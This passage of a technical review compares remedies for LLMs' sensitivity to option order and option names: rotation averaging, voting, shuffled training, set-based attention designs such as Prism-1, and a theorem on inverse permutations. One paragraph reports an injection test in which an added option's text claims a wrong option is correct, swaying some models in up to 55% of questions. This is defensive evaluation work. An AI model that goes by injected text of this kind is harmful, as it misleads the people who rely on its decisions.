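With K options, running every rotation takes K calls. The combined answer is the same whether a program lists the options as (a, b, c, d) or (b, c, d, a), because both lists have the same four rotations. The list (a, c, b, d) has a different set of four rotations, so the answer can change.

The 24 possible orders of four options form six such groups of rotations. Averaging over all 24 guarantees the same result for every starting order, because the model always gets the same set of inputs. For ten options, averaging over every order would take more than 3.6 million calls.

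Khan and colleagues measured how much of the effect remains after averaging by comparing the rotations of a list with the rotations of the reversed list. When they used one order from each group, 41.6% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers differed between the groups. When they averaged over all four orders in each group, 19.3% still differed. For Qwen3-1.7B, averaging reduced the figure from 27.7% to 15.3%.

Sorting the options before every request makes their original order irrelevant and needs only one call, but position can still affect the model's answer, and it now depends on the alphabet. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B to make typed decisions, then compared their answers with the options sorted from A to Z and from Z to A. Reversing the order changed 7.2% and 8.5% of the answers, respectively, although accuracy stayed about the same.

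Sorting the options is enough if the only aim is for identical requests to get identical decisions, for instance so that an auditor can reproduce them. It is a poor choice when the options are people, because an applicant's place in the list would depend on their name.

### Extra orders or more precise weights?

People who run models on their own computers can save memory by storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits. Khan and colleagues asked whether a fixed budget buys more accuracy if it goes to extra bits or to extra orders. They measured cost by how much weight data the computer has to read. For b bits per weight and K orders, the cost relative to a single pass with 16-bit weights is

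cost = K(b + 0.25) / 16,

where the 0.25 covers scaling factors stored with the weights.

| Weights | Orders | Cost | Accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6-bit | 1 | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6-bit | 2 | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 4-bit | 4 | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |
| 6-bit | 4 | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |

Averaging over four orders helped most at 4 bits, where it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 12.6 points. But compressing the model to 4 bits had lowered its accuracy by 14.3 points, so the 4-bit model with averaging was still slightly less accurate than a single 16-bit pass and used slightly more computing resources.

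Khan and colleagues therefore recommend using 6-bit weights and spending any remaining budget on up to four orders. If the budget doesn't cover one 6-bit pass, they recommend 4-bit weights and one order. The best balance may differ for other systems, because they simulated the compression on only two small models and used simple rounding, which loses more accuracy at 4 bits than better methods do.

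### Voting, answering first and scoring options alone

Hanna and Feng compared three remedies that need only prompts. In rotation voting, the model answers under every rotation of the options, and the most frequent choice wins. In two-stage answering, the model first writes an answer without seeing the options, then picks the option that matches it. In isolated scoring, the model sees one option at a time and scores it from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring option wins. The table gives accuracy on the 1,140 MMLU questions.

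| Method | Calls | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 59.1% | 74.3% |
| Direct answer with reasoning | 1 | 86.8% | 89.1% | 65.6% | 75.3% |
| Rotation voting | 4 | 85.4% | 82.1% | 61.9% | 75.2% |
| Rotation voting with reasoning | 4 | 90.3% | 88.9% | 70.7% | 78.4% |
| Two-stage answering | 2 | 83.1% | 81.6% | 59.4% | 68.5% |
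| Isolated scoring | 4 | 85.9% | 82.5% | 55.9% | 67.5% |

Rotation voting raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points but required four times as many calls. A single answer with reasoning raised accuracy more in every model, though it also uses more tokens and, as shown earlier, doesn't reliably make answers more stable.

Two-stage answering had mixed effects on stability. On MMLU, it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% and left Qwen's almost unchanged. On ARC-Challenge, it raised Qwen's from 14.2% to 20.0%. The second call still lists the options in some order, which can affect the match. Hanna and Feng also replaced that call with software that compares the written answer with each option by similarity of meaning. The order then had no effect, but MMLU accuracy fell to between 37% and 47%, probably because an answer written without seeing the options is often worded differently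 from them.

#### Problems with isolated scoring

Isolated scoring, where the model scores each option separately, can't have a position effect because the model never sees a list. But an option like "all of the above" makes no sense alone. On the 78 MMLU questions with such an option, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 83.3% right when it saw the whole list and 60.3% with isolated scoring. Accuracy fell by 12 to 22 points for the other three models.

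Ties are the other problem. At least 99% of the scores from GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen and Llama were multiples of 5, so two options often shared the top score. The tie-breaking rule determined whether the answer was right on 18.8% of the questions for Qwen and 21.2% for Llama. Qwen's accuracy could have been from 59.6% to 78.3%, depending on the rule. Hanna and Feng broke ties with a rule based on the options' content, so that ties could not bring back a position effect.

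### Training on shuffled orders

A developer can also train a model on options in many different orders. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared this remedy with seven others on typed decision models built from Qwen3-1.7B. The training data contained about 890,000 decisions, with the correct options spread evenly across positions. The table gives averages over seven test sets with up to 151 options. The last column counts a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order tested.

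| Method | Passes per question | Average accuracy | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 1 | 67.9% | 57.5% |
| Trained twice on the data, reshuffled | 1 | 68.6% | 58.8% |
| Trained four times, reshuffled | 1 | 67.7% | 58.2% |
| Trained four times, same order | 1 | 67.1% | 53.0% |
| Average over 2 random orders | 2 | 68.3% | 61.3% |
| Average over 8 random orders | 8 | 68.7% | 65.1% |
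| Shortlist, then rotations | 5 with 4 options, 98 with 151 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Options as a set, without retraining | 1 | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Options as a set, with training | 1 | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Reshuffling reduced the gap between the last two columns only from 10.4 to about 9.5 points. In the row for training in the same order, going through the data four times without reshuffling widened the gap to 14.2 points, probably because the model overfitted to the examples. Reshuffling therefore helped, but mostly by offsetting the damage from repetition. PriDe, which applies one correction to every question, widened the gap to 12.5 points.

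Averaging over random orders worked better, but each doubling of the number of orders brought a smaller gain. With ten options, ten rotations left a wider gap than eight random orders, which fits the earlier point that rotations keep the same options next to each other. After averaging over eight orders, the gap also grew with the length of the list, from 0.1 points with four options to 2.8 with 60.

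Huang and colleagues' shortlist method scores each option alone, then combines the rotations of the best few. The scores also set the starting order for the rotations, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the original list. But the method used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single pass. With 151 options, a typical decision took 2.8 seconds instead of 0.04.

Teng and colleagues found a larger benefit when they trained models on 9,100 decisions, each in a random order. Before training, one shuffle changed 20.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.9% of Gemma 4 12B's. It changed about 7% of each model's answers after one pass through the data and about 6% after three. Order still had some effect in both studies. Their results are compatible because Liu and colleagues' ordinary model had already trained on a large set of decisions with balanced positions, while Teng and colleagues started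 with models that had no such training.

Another approach uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give consistent answers regardless of order. Liu and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on it, one by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues and one by Chu, Wang and colleagues. The approach relies on generated text, so it doesn't suit typed decision models. The training also has to reward correct answers as well as consistency, since a model can be consistent by repeating the same mistake.

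### Training with random names

The matching remedy for label effects is to vary the option names during training so the model can't rely on them. The training design in *Narrow Decision Models* replaces 30% of the option names in its synthetic data with meaningless codes, so the model can identify those options only by their descriptions. The paper doesn't compare this with training on ordinary names, so it can't show how much the codes help.

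Teng and colleagues trained models on shuffled option orders, which pairs each letter with many different contents. They then kept the options in place and swapped only the letters. This changed 14.0% of Qwen's answers before training and 3.8% afterwards. For Gemma, the share fell from 9.1% to 5.4%. Letters have little meaning to begin with, though, so the meaning of "yes" might be harder for a model to unlearn.

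Zou and colleagues ran the clearest test of relabeled training data so far. Their agents became much more consistent after training on renamed examples.

### Turning the list into a set

The order of a list affects a transformer through causal attention and position numbers, so set-based designs change both. They start every option at the same position number. If a question fills positions 0 to 5, the first token of every option is at position 6 and the second at position 7. They also use an attention mask that lets each option's tokens take in information from the question and their own option, but not from the other options.

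"Oslo" then gets the same internal representation at the top of the list as at the bottom. The model can still combine all the options at the end, because attention computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Narrow Decision Models* uses this argument to prove invariance.

Egressy and Stühmer use an example to show why shared positions alone are not enough. One item says that Paris is great and another says that London is awful. Because the items share positions, "great" and "awful" have the same position number. If every token can also attend to every other, the model can't determine which word belongs to which city. The mask prevents this by stopping tokens in one item from attending to tokens in the other.

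McIlroy-Young, Brown and colleagues introduced this combination in 2024 as Set-Based Prompting, which changes an existing model's mask and position numbers without retraining it. Hanna and Feng report that accuracy in the original study mostly stayed within the range produced by reordering an ordinary prompt. Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM adds training and lets the prompt's tokens attend in both directions. In their tests, it matched or beat ordinary models when the options were in random order.

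Set-Based Prompting and Set-LLM both did worse on newer models. Teng and colleagues tested Set-Based Prompting, their own re-implementation of Set-LLM, and their own design, Prism-1, on five sets of decisions. All the methods except Set-Based Prompting used the same training data.

| Design | Gemma, original order | Gemma, right in both orders | Qwen, original order | Qwen, right in both orders |
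|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 80.4% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 74.3% |
| Average over rotations | 81.0% | 80.5% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Set-Based Prompting | 48.1% | 48.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Set-LLM | 75.5% | 75.5% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Prism-1 | 79.5% | 79.5% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

"Both orders" means the original order and one shuffle. Set-LLM lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. On a test that was not in the training data, it got 68.7% right with Gemma, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary list. Teng and colleagues attribute this to the two-way attention, which these models had not used in their original training.

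Prism-1 keeps the usual one-way reading and gives each option k its own block after the question. At the end of the block, it compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the option is correct:

s_k = log P(yes) − log P(no).

It then turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as other typed decision models. This is isolated scoring in a single pass, but it produces exact probabilities instead of round numbers, so ties are much less likely. Prism-1 was about as accurate as the ordinary list in the original order, and more accurate when only answers that stayed the same after a shuffle counted. On the unfamiliar test, it scored about four points lower than the ordinary list.

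Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with a smaller model. Their set-based version was as accurate as the ordinary one and lost no accuracy when the order changed. Each training step took about 1.2 times as long. A typical decision took 44 milliseconds instead of 41 when there were 151 options, and 598 instead of 413 when the documents were long.

Changing the mask and positions without retraining lowered the score of Liu and colleagues' model by only 1.1 points, while Set-Based Prompting did badly on Teng and colleagues' models. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' model had already learned to score each option at its last token, so the change disrupted it less.

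The model needs to encode each option together with the question. Liu and colleagues also tried encoding each option without the question, and average accuracy fell by 7.4 points. On questions that asked which option was not true, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 44.4%.

All of these designs require access to the inside of the model. Customers of a hosted model can't add them, but its provider can.

### Do the options need to see each other?

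When a model processes options in isolation, its representation of each one can't reflect the others, which might make close comparisons harder. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this without retraining. It sorts the options, then numbers the positions separately for each one so that it appears to come last. If the sorted options are a, b and c, the order is (b, c, a) for option a, (c, a, b) for option b and (a, b, c) for option c. Each option's representation can therefore reflect all the others, whatever order the user supplied. The simplest version sorts by text, so its results may still depend on an arbitrary convention.

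*Narrow Decision Models* has the model read each option separately, then compares them in a small extra network without position numbers. This raised accuracy from 65.5% to 70.5%. Teng and colleagues added a comparison step to Prism-1 and gained less than one point, which they attribute to the extra capacity. The model in *Narrow Decision Models* is much smaller and may benefit more from a comparison step, but neither study tested this.

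Isolating the options from each other has a security benefit that order invariance alone doesn't provide. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text claimed that a particular wrong option was correct. With Set-Based Prompting, this moved one model's answer to that wrong option in 55% of questions and the other model's in 31%. With Set-LLM, the figures were 23% and 15%. The attack never worked on Prism-1, where the text of one option can't affect another option's score.

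### Names still matter

A model that ignores the order of options can still be influenced by their names. Laya, for example, still preferred some letters after Khan and L retrained it. Swapping "yes" and "no" changes the text inside each option, so a set-based model receives different input and can give a different answer.

Lettering options by their position in the list also undoes the benefit of a set-based design, because moving an option changes its letter. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from one of their datasets for this reason. A developer can get invariance to both order and names by isolating the options and leaving the names out of the input, as VON does.

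### A limit on undoing a shuffle

A model would be invariant to the order of the options if it internally restored them to a standard order. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, prove that a simplified version of the usual transformer can't do this, even when the input states exactly how to undo the shuffle.

Let Y be the original list and P the matrix that shuffles it. The model receives P and the shuffled list PY and must reproduce Y. For any P that moves at least one item, any number of layers and any weights, there is some list Y that the model fails to reproduce.

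The reason is causal attention, which stops each position from taking in anything from later positions. To turn (b, a) back into (a, b), the model would have to move a from the second position to the first. Undoing any shuffle that changes the order requires at least one such move toward the front.

The proof assumes a model with attention layers but without the other processing layers of real transformers, and with a very simple way of representing positions. The model must also output the restored list without any extra tokens. More training data would not help, because the result is about what such a model can compute at all.

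Alur and colleagues give two ways to overcome the limit, both of which need only two layers. One lets attention run in both directions. The other adds blank tokens after the input, where they can draw on the whole list and hold the restored version. Alur and colleagues suggest that reasoning tokens may help language models partly for the same reason, regardless of the tokens' content.

The theorem rules out only one way to achieve invariance. A model that scores every option the same way regardless of its position, as Prism-1 does, doesn't have to restore the list.

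### Rounding

The set-based guarantees hold for exact arithmetic, but computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. *Narrow Decision Models* reports that shuffling the options of 905 questions moved no probability by more than 0.000002 and changed no choices. An untrained Qwen3-0.6B, which read the options as an ordinary list, changed 41% of its answers.

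Rounding matters more when a model computes with fewer digits. Egressy and Stühmer had to run their models at higher numerical precision to guarantee invariance, which made them slower. Yoon and colleagues describe a worse problem in PINE, an earlier method that arranges the options by their attention scores. In a common 16-bit number format, some of these scores come out equal, and the original order can then affect the result.

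### When an option depends on the others

Set-based designs assume that each option makes sense without the others, which isn't true of "none of the above" or of the options in an odd-one-out question.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem for models that score each option separately. Suppose two options have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and someone adds a reworded copy of the first. The copy gets about the same score, so the first option and its copy each end up with about 37.5%, and the second option with 25%. The original options keep their ranking, but a system that acts only when an option is above 50% would stop acting. Teng and colleagues suggest merging duplicates before the model reads them.

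For lists that mix both kinds of question, Yoon and colleagues run both the original model and the invariant one, add 0.2 to the probability of the original model's answer, and take whichever answer then scores higher. On MMLU, this made answers less sensitive to order while keeping the original accuracy. But it no longer guarantees that order has no effect, because some answers still come from the original model.
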